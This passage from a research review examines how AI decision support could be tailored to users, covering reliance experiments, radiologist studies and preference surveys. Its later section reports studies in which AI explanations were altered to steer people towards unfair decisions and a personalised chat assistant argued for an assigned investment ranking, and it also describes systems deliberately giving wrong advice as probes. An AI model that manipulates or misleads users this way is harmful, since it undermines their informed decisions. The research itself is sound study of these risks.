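Participants who were not overreliers behaved differently once their support changed. In the experiment with 147 people, they had ten minutes of mixed support before their policy began. Afterwards they followed 22% of wrong recommendations, whichever policy they received, but 58% of second-best ones. Swaroop and colleagues infer that these people had learned to check the advice. A second-best medicine passes a check because it treats the alien, and someone who stops at that check will not find the better one.

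In the larger experiment, the policy designed for people labelled "not an overrelier" began after about six minutes. Those who stayed on mixed support followed 18% of wrong recommendations, while those who switched to the policy followed 41%. Some of this second group checked the advice, some ignored it and some accepted it uncritically. The label had described how they behaved with mixed support, but it no longer described many of them well once the system acted on it.

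People given the overreliers' policy also seem to have adapted to it. They accepted more of the second-best advice and worked faster. This was fairly safe because the system no longer showed them any wrong advice, but in real use some would get through, and the same habit could lead to mistakes.

The researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the data, so a new experiment needs to test them. If it confirms them, a system should take account of the support a person has already received. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that full reinforcement learning could do this, though it would be harder to train on noisy human behaviour.

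### Using probes outside the laboratory

A practical drawback of probes is that the system must sometimes mislead its users. This wastes half a minute on a puzzle about aliens, but a hospital system could not risk giving wrong advice about a real patient. It would need invented cases or a way to step in before anyone acted. Swaroop and colleagues note that doctors would know if a patient was fake, and people who recognise a test may behave more carefully than usual.

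Users who learn that a system sometimes gives deliberately wrong advice may also distrust its good advice, which would cause underreliance. The experiments did not test this. Probes may suit work where people already expect tests, such as airport baggage screening. Swaroop and colleagues mention that similar checks help keep staff alert there. Probes could also show an employer that staff have stopped checking the AI, even if everyone then gets the same remedy.

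### Adapting to trust

Someone's willingness to take advice can change within minutes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after every decision, and changed the AI's next piece of advice when the rating was very low or very high. Their system responds to a person's current trust instead of sorting people into types, and does not require information about whether the AI is right about the case.

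Lay people answered school science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed invented patients by choosing from four conditions. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and then learned the right answer.

Trust strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

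If a person's trust was below 5, the system added a short explanation of why its answer was right. If trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers compared this with showing no explanations and with showing the same kind of explanation every time, using 30 lay people or 20 doctors per condition. They counted only the cases in which the person had first disagreed with the AI:

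- when trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%
- when trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%

These gains are relative to showing no explanations. They would be smaller across all decisions, because people often agreed with the AI or had moderate trust in it.

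The comparison with constant explanations is more important for tailoring. Constant explanations generally helped less, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall. In two of the three settings, supporting explanations reduced errors of reliance when trust was low but not across all decisions, which suggests they did harm when trust was higher. This would be a crossover between moments rather than between people. However, the paper reports significance tests only for comparisons with no explanations, and the groups were small. The support could also have affected who reported low trust and when, so the low-trust decisions in one condition may have come from different kinds of people than those in another.

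Some of the benefit may have come from waiting, because people had to wait 15 seconds before answering when supporting explanations appeared. In a separate test with lay people, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. The researchers did not test a pause on every decision, so it is unclear whether the pause had to depend on trust to work.

Low trust can also be justified. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the AI 71%, so a doctor who had noticed this had good reason to doubt the AI. The system would still have given that doctor arguments for the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems could compare a person's trust with the AI's actual reliability.

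Few people would rate their trust after every decision at work, so the researchers tried to infer it from behaviour. They used records such as how often the AI had recently been right and how its accuracy compared with the user's. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings. No method scored above 0.5 at spotting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means no missed moments and no false alarms. For now, this kind of support depends on asking people how much they trust the AI.

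### Learning from each person's results

A system can also try several forms of support and keep whichever works best for each person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* introduced Modiste, a tool that does this and also adapts the support to the case.

The more successful version of Modiste chooses support based on how the person did on the most similar cases they have already decided. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has to identify a blurred photo of a deer. On similar photos, she was wrong 60% of the time alone, 50% with a summary of other people's answers, and 10% with a model's prediction. Modiste would usually show her the model's prediction. It also tries forms of support that it has little data on, in case one of them works better. After each decision, it updates its estimates based on whether she was right.

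The researchers tested Modiste on 80 people. In one task, 30 people identified animals in 100 images. The researchers made every animal except birds hard to recognise. They also made the model reliable on deer and cats, and other people's answers reliable on horses and frogs. In the last ten decisions, people using Modiste made significantly fewer errors than people who always had the same form of support, and than people whose support was chosen by majority vote among policies Modiste had learned for ten earlier participants (p < .001 for each comparison).

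Personalised support did better than the majority vote, but this is better evidence for adapting support to the case than to the person. The same support was reliable for a given animal whoever was looking, so one simple rule, such as "show the model's prediction for deer", should have suited nearly everyone. The majority vote may have done worse because Modiste had only 100 decisions from which to learn each of the ten policies. Each condition also had only five people.

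People could differ more on the other task. Fifty people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Modiste learned different policies for different people. For example, it often didn't show the model's answers to mathematics questions to people who were good at mathematics. People who used Modiste did better than those who never saw the model's answers (p < .01), but no better than those who always saw them.

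The researchers explain that most participants were better off with the model's answers, so there was little to gain from hiding them. The model, a version of GPT-3.5, was weak at mathematics. Current models rarely get such questions wrong, which would leave even fewer cases where a person does better alone.

Like the reinforcement-learning system, Modiste needs quick feedback on whether each decision was right, so it would suit a student's exercises better than a doctor's diagnoses.

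### Estimating who is more likely to be right

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) adapted support to both the person and the case without waiting for feedback. They estimated how likely a person was to be right about each case and compared this with the AI's confidence.

Participants first judged 20 people's incomes alone, using five facts about each. From these answers, the system worked out a set of if-then rules that seemed to describe how the participant decided, and she could then correct them. For a new case, the system found the ten most similar people whose incomes it knew, and applied her rules to predict what she would have answered. Each similar person counted for

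w × (1 if her predicted answer was right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5

where w = 2 / (2 + d), and d is how different that person is from the new case. The system averaged the ten results. The less similar a case is, the closer its contribution moves to 0.5, which is the same as guessing. If all ten were at a distance of 2 and her rules gave the right answer for eight of them, her estimated chance of being right would be 65%. If the AI's confidence was 60%, the system would treat her as the better judge.

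In a test with 30 people, the rules predicted 80.7% of their later answers. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, the method correctly identified which one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% when using only whether the AI's confidence was above 70%. A small study found that people's own confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, so it could not be used instead.

The main experiment had 293 participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers used the estimates in three ways:

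| Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 72.1% |
| **AI's answer and confidence** | 72.0% |
| **Both chances of being right, with AI's answer** | 75.8% |
| **Decide first if the person is the better judge, otherwise see advice first** | 76.7% |
| **Explanation only if the person is the better judge, otherwise advice too** | 75.4% |

Only the version that changed the order of the decision was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = .027). The other two came close to significance (p = .078 for both). People using the adaptive versions followed less of the AI's wrong advice but did not clearly reject more of its correct advice.

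Ma and colleagues compared tailoring with a design based on the AI's confidence. A fairer test would include two other common designs, one in which users always decide first and one in which they always see only explanations, since both can reduce overreliance without estimating the user's skill. Ma and colleagues also did not try using an average person's rules for everyone. If most people misjudge the same profiles, one set of rules might work nearly as well, and users would not each have to judge 20 cases and edit their own rules.

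Of the 59 participants who were shown the estimates, 14 doubted that the system could judge their ability, 15 ignored the numbers, and five became less confident when their own estimate was low.

### Responding to the user's first answer

The system in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) uses much less information about the user. It uses only her first answer to the current case, and shows its advice if the advice is likely to be closer to the truth than her answer. Everyone gets the same policy, so the system adapts to the case and to the user's first answer, but not to her lasting traits or skills.

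The task was to estimate the risk that a defendant, if released before trial, would commit another crime or fail to appear in court. The researchers trained the system on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. They knew what each defendant had gone on to do, so the system could learn to predict when an algorithm's estimate would be closer to the outcome than the person's. They then tested the system on 1,096 people, who each assessed 50 defendants.

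Noti and Chen scored estimates as 1 minus the squared error. If someone estimates a defendant's risk at 30% and he causes no trouble, the error is 0.3 and the score is 0.91. They also used a score without squaring, which would be 0.70 here.

| When people saw the advice | Squared-error score | Simple score |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| **At random, about a third of the time** | 0.755 | 0.578 |
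| **Always, after a first answer** | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| **When the system expected it to help** | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| **Only when it was closer to the truth** | 0.825 | 0.653 |

Selective advice beat constant advice on both scores. The comparison is strong because people given constant advice also decided before seeing it, a design that had produced the best human estimates in an earlier study of the same task. Selective advice also beat advice given at random times, so the gain did not come simply from showing less advice.

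The last row shows what a system could achieve with perfect information about when its advice was better, which Buçinca's and Swaroop's systems had. The trained system was right about this 74% of the time. It achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over constant advice on the squared-error score, and nearly three fifths on the simple score. Results from systems with perfect information about the AI's errors may therefore greatly overstate what a real system could do.

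The improvement also involved a trade-off. When Noti and Chen counted every estimate above 30% as "high risk", people with selective advice wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who caused no trouble as high risk, compared with 38% for people with constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who did cause trouble, compared with 42% for people with constant advice. A court that worried most about missed risks might prefer constant advice, despite its lower scores.

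Withholding some advice also changed how people treated the rest. Among people who saw advice at random times, those who happened to see less of it were more likely to adopt it exactly (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. In the 2024 alien study, Swaroop and colleagues found a similar effect when people had no timer, but not when they were under time pressure. Where the effect occurs, a system that shows only some of its advice has to select it well, because people will put more weight on any errors that get through.

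Constant advice had a different drawback. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving estimates of zero themselves, even in their first answers. People without advice estimated a risk of zero 10.5% of the time, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. People with selective advice still gave estimates of zero 11% of the time, again with better than average accuracy.

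## Evidence from professionals and from surveys of users

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students, with little training in the task and little to lose from mistakes. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) measured how much AI help changed the accuracy of 140 radiologists, who read X-rays and other scans for a living. The help made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate, but nothing the researchers knew about them reliably predicted who would benefit.

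### Which radiologists gain from AI

Each radiologist read 60 chest X-ray cases and gave a probability, from 0 to 100, for each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Most read half their cases with the AI's probabilities and half without. The other 33 read every case both ways. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference probability. If the reference was 80 and a radiologist estimated 60 alone and 70 with the AI, the AI had reduced her error by 10 points.

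Averaged over all findings, AI's effect ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error for one radiologist to a 1.3-point increase for another. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The researchers split the 136 radiologists who answered a survey into those who gained more than the median from AI and those who gained less. After an adjustment for luck, AI reduced errors by 0.47 points in the group that gained more and increased them by 0.36 in the other, so the overall effect was close to zero.

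Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would gain more, using three facts: whether they had more than six years' experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. Errors fell by 0.07 points in the group with the higher predicted gain and 0.09 points in the group with the lower one, so the prediction failed to identify those who gained more. However, a rough calculation from the margins of error suggests that these facts could still account for up to half of the gap between the two halves of the sample.

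The researchers conclude that AI assistance should not be one-size-fits-all. Some radiologists did better with AI and others without it. But giving AI only to the half who gained more would have reduced the average error by about 0.24 points, compared with 0.06 for giving it to everyone. Even if a hospital could sort its radiologists perfectly, tailoring would gain only about 0.18 points. Many of the 15 findings are rare, which keeps average errors small, so the gain could be larger for common ones. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, AI's effect on individuals ranged from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

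The AI showed only probabilities, so the study tested whether to give a radiologist AI predictions at all and could not test which explanation would suit her.

### Why weaker radiologists can seem to gain more

Yu and colleagues found no reliable sign that AI helps the least accurate radiologists most, and they show how an analysis can produce that result by mistake.

A radiologist's gain from AI is her error without it minus her error with it. If by chance she does badly on the cases she reads alone, her gain looks larger even if the AI didn't help her. When the researchers measured skill and gain on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points of extra gain (p < .001). When they measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, the association was no longer significant. Radiologists who were more accurate alone were still more accurate with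 AI.

The quality of the AI's advice mattered more than which radiologist received it. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. In the very rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 16.8 points.

*The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, an earlier review of studies on chest scans, reports that some studies found larger gains from AI for less experienced doctors and others found the opposite. In another earlier paper, *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, average scores rose from about 600 by 20 points for junior doctors, 25 for intermediate doctors and 17 for senior doctors. All 111 doctors read their first 50 X-rays alone and the next 50 with AI, so practice or easier X-rays could account for some of the rise.

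Experience may still affect how people respond to wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which the AI was most likely to mislead junior radiologists. When heatmaps showed which parts of the image the AI had used, radiologists accepted its errors about half as often, 17.8% of the time. The reduction was significant at every level of experience, so a hospital could give heatmaps to all its radiologists, regardless of seniority.

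Explanations had less consistent effects in a small study of ultrasound. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate fetal age from scans. Seeing the AI's prediction cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation then helped some of them and made others less accurate. It raised their confidence but did not change how much they relied on the AI. The same ten sonographers would need to be tested again to show whether the differences in how explanations affected their accuracy were lasting or due to chance.

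### Doctors who reject good advice

Laboratory researchers have worried most about people accepting wrong advice. In several studies of doctors, rejecting right advice did more damage.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding in the brain on 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with its answer and annotations on the scan. Underreliance reduced accuracy more than overreliance did, and doctors tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Annotations reduced underreliance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

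*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on what appears to be the same trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI was right about 80% of the scans. On those scans, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A doctor who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time with the advice. The 1.84 figure leaves out the scans the AI got wrong, and it combines the effect of the annotations with that of the advice itself.

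The finding about underreliance may partly reflect how often the AI was right. With 80% accuracy, each set of 50 scans gave a doctor 40 chances to reject right advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rejected 15% of the right advice and accepted 40% of the wrong advice. She would make six mistakes by rejecting advice and four by accepting it, even though she judged wrong advice much less reliably than right advice. A hospital would want to reduce both kinds of mistake, but it stands to gain more from reducing underreliance when its AI is more accurate.

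*Calibrating Reliance* found a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals doing six kinds of diagnosis, including reading knee scans and heart traces. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and rejecting good advice was the more common and more harmful problem. The participants decided before seeing the AI's answer, which may have contributed to this.

In another recent study, deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not protect physicians from bad advice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds while the AI's accuracy dropped in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Even when asked directly, only 37.5% said the AI had got worse. In the final stage, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who decided first were right 52%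 of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, that gap could be chance, but the study shows no sign of the benefit that cognitive forcing had in the meal experiment. One possible reason is that the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and images in that stage, so the physicians' first answers may have been poor too.

### The format that doctors know is not always the best one

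Professionals' results also depend on the kind of explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people. The clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 healthcare practitioners, written explanations led to severe overreliance but could help when combined with heatmaps.

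*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for a language model to explain its suggestions to radiologists. Radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, which lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors use that format every day, so a designer who asked them what they wanted might well have chosen it.

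### What people say they want

Doctors and patients seem to want somewhat different explanations. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients considered explanations of AI diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of what caused a condition and how it worked, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations.

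This difference doesn't establish that patients and doctors were most satisfied with different types of explanation. Patients could like counterfactuals more than doctors do while both groups like causal explanations best. The study also measured satisfaction rather than whether either group made better decisions.

*Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) is a review of 124 papers, published between 2017 and 2022, that tested explanations from recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, on users. The papers contained 158 studies, 114 of which recorded participants' ages, but few studies in this field have examined how different users perceive explanations. The participants often did not resemble the people who use such systems. Researchers also defined their outcomes so inconsistently that Wardatzky and colleagues could not combine the results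 in a meta-analysis. For example, researchers who claimed to test whether users could correct a system actually asked users how much control they felt they had.

In *Is More Always Better?* (2022), Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues studied whether people want different amounts of detail in explanations. They built a system that recommended tweets to researchers based on their publications and explained the recommendations at three levels of detail. The basic explanation highlighted the words in a tweet that matched the user's interests. The intermediate one was a grid showing how closely each interest matched each keyword. The advanced one was a diagram of the steps in the algorithm. Thirty-one people rated all three on seven qualities, including trust and efficiency, and answered questions about six traits.

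The researchers found that a trait changed how people rated the levels of detail in six of 42 combinations of trait and quality. Chance alone would produce about two such results. The smallest p-value was .03, so none of the six would remain significant after a standard correction for 42 tests.

Participants' comments suggest another reason for one of these results. People with high need for cognition were dissatisfied with the advanced explanation, although they are supposed to enjoy complexity. They made 12 of the 15 critical comments about it. Some complained that the text was too small to read, or that the diagram showed the same made-up values for every tweet. People who wanted to study the diagram were probably the first to notice these faults. Fixing them might have removed the difference between the groups, and would have given everyone a better explanation.

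Most participants liked choosing the level of detail because what they wanted depended on the situation. One said they would want more detail when something went wrong. A "more" button can let users get that detail without a personality test, although they may not always know when they need to press it.

### Why preferences are weak evidence

People can prefer a system that helps them less, as in the driving simulation. Their first impressions may also differ from their later views. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, based on the views of Australian critical-care clinicians, distinguishes how useful an explanation seems at first from how useful clinicians find it through experience.

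People can also be wrong about what affects them. Wardatzky and colleagues describe a study of music recommendations in which people with different personalities responded to different persuasive messages, but were not very good at judging which kind would persuade them most.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) compared people's choices with the reasons they gave. Fifty people saw pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have AI help them write. They mostly chose the email that would take more effort, and urgency made almost no difference. Yet when they ranked four possible reasons for their choices, urgency came first on average.

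The researchers then tried to predict the choices with a rule that weighted the four factors. The rule was right 57.7% of the time when the weights came from people's stated reasons, 58.9% when all four weights were equal, and 61.3% when the weights came from people's actual choices.

Lai and colleagues call this a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at averages of 2.06 and 2.18 out of four, and even the best rule was only a few points ahead of the others. Participants also chose between imaginary emails, so the experiment compared two kinds of preference and didn't measure whether help benefited them. It shows that people may misreport why they want help. A system that learned from their choices would predict what they want more accurately, but those choices wouldn't show whether the help improved their work.

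### Explanations that nobody opens

Designers can fairly reply to this criticism of preferences that an explanation cannot help someone who does not read it. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), pathologists could choose to open explanations of the AI's findings. Nearly half of the 29 participants never opened one, and only four opened more than half of the explanations. Those who opened any spent about four seconds on each. The researchers think time pressure was the likely reason.

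Fatigue may also matter. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports on a trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on.

A more popular explanation can therefore be better even if it is less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people read a detailed explanation in 10% of decisions and it corrects 10% of those, or 1% of all decisions. If they read a shorter explanation in half of decisions and it corrects 4% of those, it corrects 2% of all decisions.

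This evidence is a reason to measure how often people open an explanation and how well they decide afterwards, neither of which a satisfaction rating measures. The evidence only weakly supports tailoring explanations by personality. If doctors skip explanations because they are busy, a shorter one placed beside the scan might help nearly all of them. Some doctors may also be right to skip the explanation when the scan is clear.

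### Fitting explanations to a role

A doctor and a patient may need different explanations because they have different things to decide. Tailoring to a role therefore rests on different grounds from tailoring to a personality, which assumes that two people making the same decision need different help. The roles around a diagnostic system might look like this:

| Role | What the person has to decide | What could help | How to test it |
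|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | Whether the diagnosis is right | Evidence for and against it in this patient's scan | Accuracy of final diagnoses |
| **Patient** | Whether to agree to treatment | What the diagnosis rests on and what could change it | Whether the patient understands the options |
| **Auditor** | Whether the hospital should keep using the system | Error rates for different groups of patients | Whether auditors find known faults |
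| **Developer** | What to fix | Which inputs lead to errors | Whether the system improves |

A heatmap of one scan would not show an auditor whether the system fails more often on older patients. A table of error rates by age would, but it would give a doctor little information about which parts of a particular scan influenced the AI's output. It is therefore much more plausible that doctors and auditors would each do better with a different explanation than that agreeable and disagreeable radiologists would. Matching explanations to roles is also easier, because a hospital already knows who its doctors are and can give them a different screen from its auditors.

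These advantages don't guarantee that a particular explanation will work. Radiologists did worse with the differential diagnosis, although it seemed to suit their profession. Researchers still have to compare explanations within each role, using the results that matter there.

As a basis for tailoring AI advice, expertise falls between role and personality. A radiologist and an emergency doctor may read the same X-ray to answer the same question, but the radiologist has far more training. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which annotations on X-rays significantly helped non-radiologist doctors but not radiologists. Since the annotations did not make radiologists worse, a hospital could show them to both groups unless they slowed radiologists down.

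Within a single role, job titles and years of experience may be poor predictors of what each person needs. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with and without AI on cases like those she will see at work. A hospital could test different explanations the same way, using enough cases to distinguish her real response from chance.

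## Manipulation, privacy and unequal treatment

Some objections to tailoring would remain even if a system sorted its users perfectly. A company that knows which explanation helps a person decide well may also know which one would get her to accept a bad offer. Tailoring also requires information about each user, and it means treating people who face the same decision differently.

### Altering explanations to steer people

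Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether someone could steer people's decisions by changing only the AI's explanation. The four tasks were predicting incomes, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, spotting bias in short texts, and spotting toxic content in short texts. For each task, they recorded how 42 to 80 people decided after seeing the AI's answer and a chart of weights explaining it. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the answer and the chart. It predicted about 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

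To steer people towards a chosen decision, a program searched for the weights that the network predicted would make that decision most likely. The AI's answer stayed the same, and the weights still had to add up in its favour. Suppose the AI predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, mainly because of her degree. An altered chart could shrink the bar for her degree and add a long bar for her working hours that counted against the prediction, so that the total only just favoured "more". A reader might doubt the AI's answer as a result. The search started from random numbers, so the final chart did not have to reflect what had influenced the AI.

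In the harmful version, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions unfair, for example by getting them to judge men as high earners and women as low earners. They compared new participants who saw altered charts with others who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP charts. In the reoffending task, the altered charts widened the gap between Black and white defendants in how often people wrongly predicted they would reoffend. Li and Yin measured two such gaps in each of four tasks and report significant increases in three of the eight, so the method worked less consistently than their phrase "easily influenced" suggests.

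In the helpful version, the altered charts steered people towards the answer most likely to be right, as estimated by a method that combines human judgements with the AI's. They made people significantly more accurate than the ordinary charts did on three of the four tasks. The exception was spotting toxic content, where people with ordinary charts were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered charts about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the ordinary ones, and Li and Yin conclude that people usually fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of chart, and the questionnaire didn't ask whether anything looked odd. The result shows that satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal this kind of manipulation. It is weaker evidence that people would miss it even if they had been warned.

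Even the helpful charts could leave users with false beliefs about the AI. A loan officer who saw one might give an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal.

Li and Yin fitted one model per task to everyone's decisions, so this kind of steering does not depend on tailoring to individuals. A rule that everyone must see the same explanation would not have prevented it. Designers might steer people more effectively with models of individual users, but the experiment did not test that. The same technique made decisions less fair in some tests and more accurate in others, depending on the target its designers chose. Whether a system is designed to improve decisions or to win acceptance matters more as it gets better at predicting its users.

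### Personal arguments for a fixed recommendation

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) studied the use of personal information to steer people. They asked 240 American adults with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss the ranking with a chat assistant, and then rank the companies again. The companies were real but anonymised, and the researchers chose ones that were similarly attractive, so there was no right order. The assistant argued for one of the six possible orders, which the researchers assigned without regard to the participant's own ranking.

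The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation separately. In style-based personalisation, the assistant matched its tone, punctuation and reply length to the participant's Big Five scores. In context-based personalisation, it connected its arguments to the participant's values and to facts about their life, such as job, income or household. All participants had the same information about the companies.

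| Outcome | Without style | With style | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changed their ranking** | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| **Average move towards the AI's ranking (4 at most)** | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| **Felt influenced (1 to 7)** | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| **Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7)** | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| **Trusted its performance (0 to 7)** | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |

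Context-based personalisation significantly changed the first three outcomes. Style-based personalisation had no reliable effect on any of them; the difference in how many people changed their ranking was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. Neither kind reliably changed people's opinion of the AI, including how intelligent or likeable they found it. A company that measured only trust and satisfaction would therefore have missed the effect on decisions.

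The effect was narrower than the change in rankings suggests. People also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and these ratings moved just as far towards the AI's order with or without the personal arguments. Nobody had money at stake, and everyone made their second ranking straight after a conversation of at most ten minutes.

Rahman and colleagues also emphasise that people who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards it, while rating its advice as less correct. This is weaker evidence that people were persuaded unwillingly than it seems, because these people had the most room to move, and the low ratings may have come from those who did not move. When the researchers measured movement as a share of the room available, they found moderate evidence that how far people started from the AI's view made no difference.

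Less experienced investors felt more influenced by the AI than experienced ones did (5.14 versus 4.29). But the study found no reliable sign that personalisation affected less experienced investors more.

A person's circumstances can justify different advice. For example, someone about to retire may sensibly prefer a steadier company. In this experiment, however, the assistant would have used her retirement to argue for whichever order the researchers had assigned. Manipulation is a much stronger objection to a system that uses personal facts to sell a fixed recommendation than to one that uses them to decide what to recommend. Users may struggle to tell which kind of system they are using. This is already a practical concern, because in June 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets people connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT and save personal details for later advice.

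### Changing the tone

A designer can also change an explanation's tone without changing its content. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 845 people in total. Participants rated how much they wanted to watch invented films, gave their views on controversial topics, or predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They first saw an explanation in a neutral tone, then the same content in an assigned tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous.

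On controversial topics, tone affected how much people agreed with the AI's argument, regardless of their age, gender or personality. In the film experiment, older people tended to respond better to formal advertisements and worse to romantic ones. Gender also changed the effect of tone in the film and reoffending experiments, but follow-up tests found no significant difference for any particular tone. No correlation with personality was significant in any of the three experiments.

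Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influences older users more, but this conclusion relies mainly on the film experiment. In the reoffending experiment, the strongest trends were in the opposite direction, with older people changing their predictions less, although these trends were not significant.

The film result may be a crossover, with a formal tone working best on older people and a romantic one on younger people. But the study measured people's interest in a film after they read an advertisement for it, and a romantic tone doesn't tell them whether they will enjoy it. The finding would be more useful for selling films than for helping people choose them. Participants hoped that adjusting the tone could make explanations clearer and more empathetic, but some worried about manipulation and bias.

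### Personal data and labels

Tailoring by personality, age or ability requires data that people may not want to share. Participants in the stock experiment knowingly told the researchers their income, ethnicity, household circumstances and values. Rahman and colleagues note that real systems may instead infer this information from past conversations, and that these inferences may be wrong or undisclosed. Users who don't know what a system has inferred about them can't correct it as they could a mistake on a form.

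A system can also stereotype people even when its data is accurate. In the film experiment, the correlation between age and people's response to a formal tone was 0.31, one of the study's strongest links with a user characteristic. A system that used age to guess whether someone would respond better than average to that tone would be right only about 60% of the time.

Data collected to help people can also be used to exploit them. A dishonest salesman could use a record of which explanations lead a person to accept bad advice. Designers can reduce this risk by adapting explanations and advice to the case or the person's role, which a system often already knows. Noti and Chen's system, for example, used only the person's first answer to the current case to decide whether to show its advice.

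Labelling people raises another problem, because a system might show less advice to someone it labels an overrelier. Unlike the system in the alien experiments, a real one would sometimes withhold correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 doctors are overreliers, and the system classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would label 18 of the overreliers and eight of the other 80 doctors, so nearly a third of the labelled doctors would be wrongly labelled. Those eight would lose advice that their colleagues still received, even though they had been checking the advice properly. They might also be held responsible for mistakes that the hidden advice would have prevented.

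A doctor labelled as overreliant could find the label hard to lose, because if the system stops showing her doubtful advice, it can no longer observe her rejecting it. If overreliance is more common among new staff or people working in a second language, the system would also give those groups less information.

The best defence of such a system is that a patient whose doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis may be harmed far more than a doctor who is shown less than her colleagues. That is a good reason to address overreliance, but the hospital doesn't have to hide advice to do so. It could ask the doctor to decide first and then show her everything. It could also tell her about the label and let her challenge it or take a new test. If everyone did equally well with the same safeguard, as the alien experiments suggested they might, nobody would need a label.

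### Whether one design is fair to everyone

Supporters of tailoring can reply that the same screen helps some users more than others. In the tutoring study by Conati's group, explanations seemed to make hints clearer for good readers and more confusing for poor ones. A blind user gets nothing from a chart that has no text equivalent.

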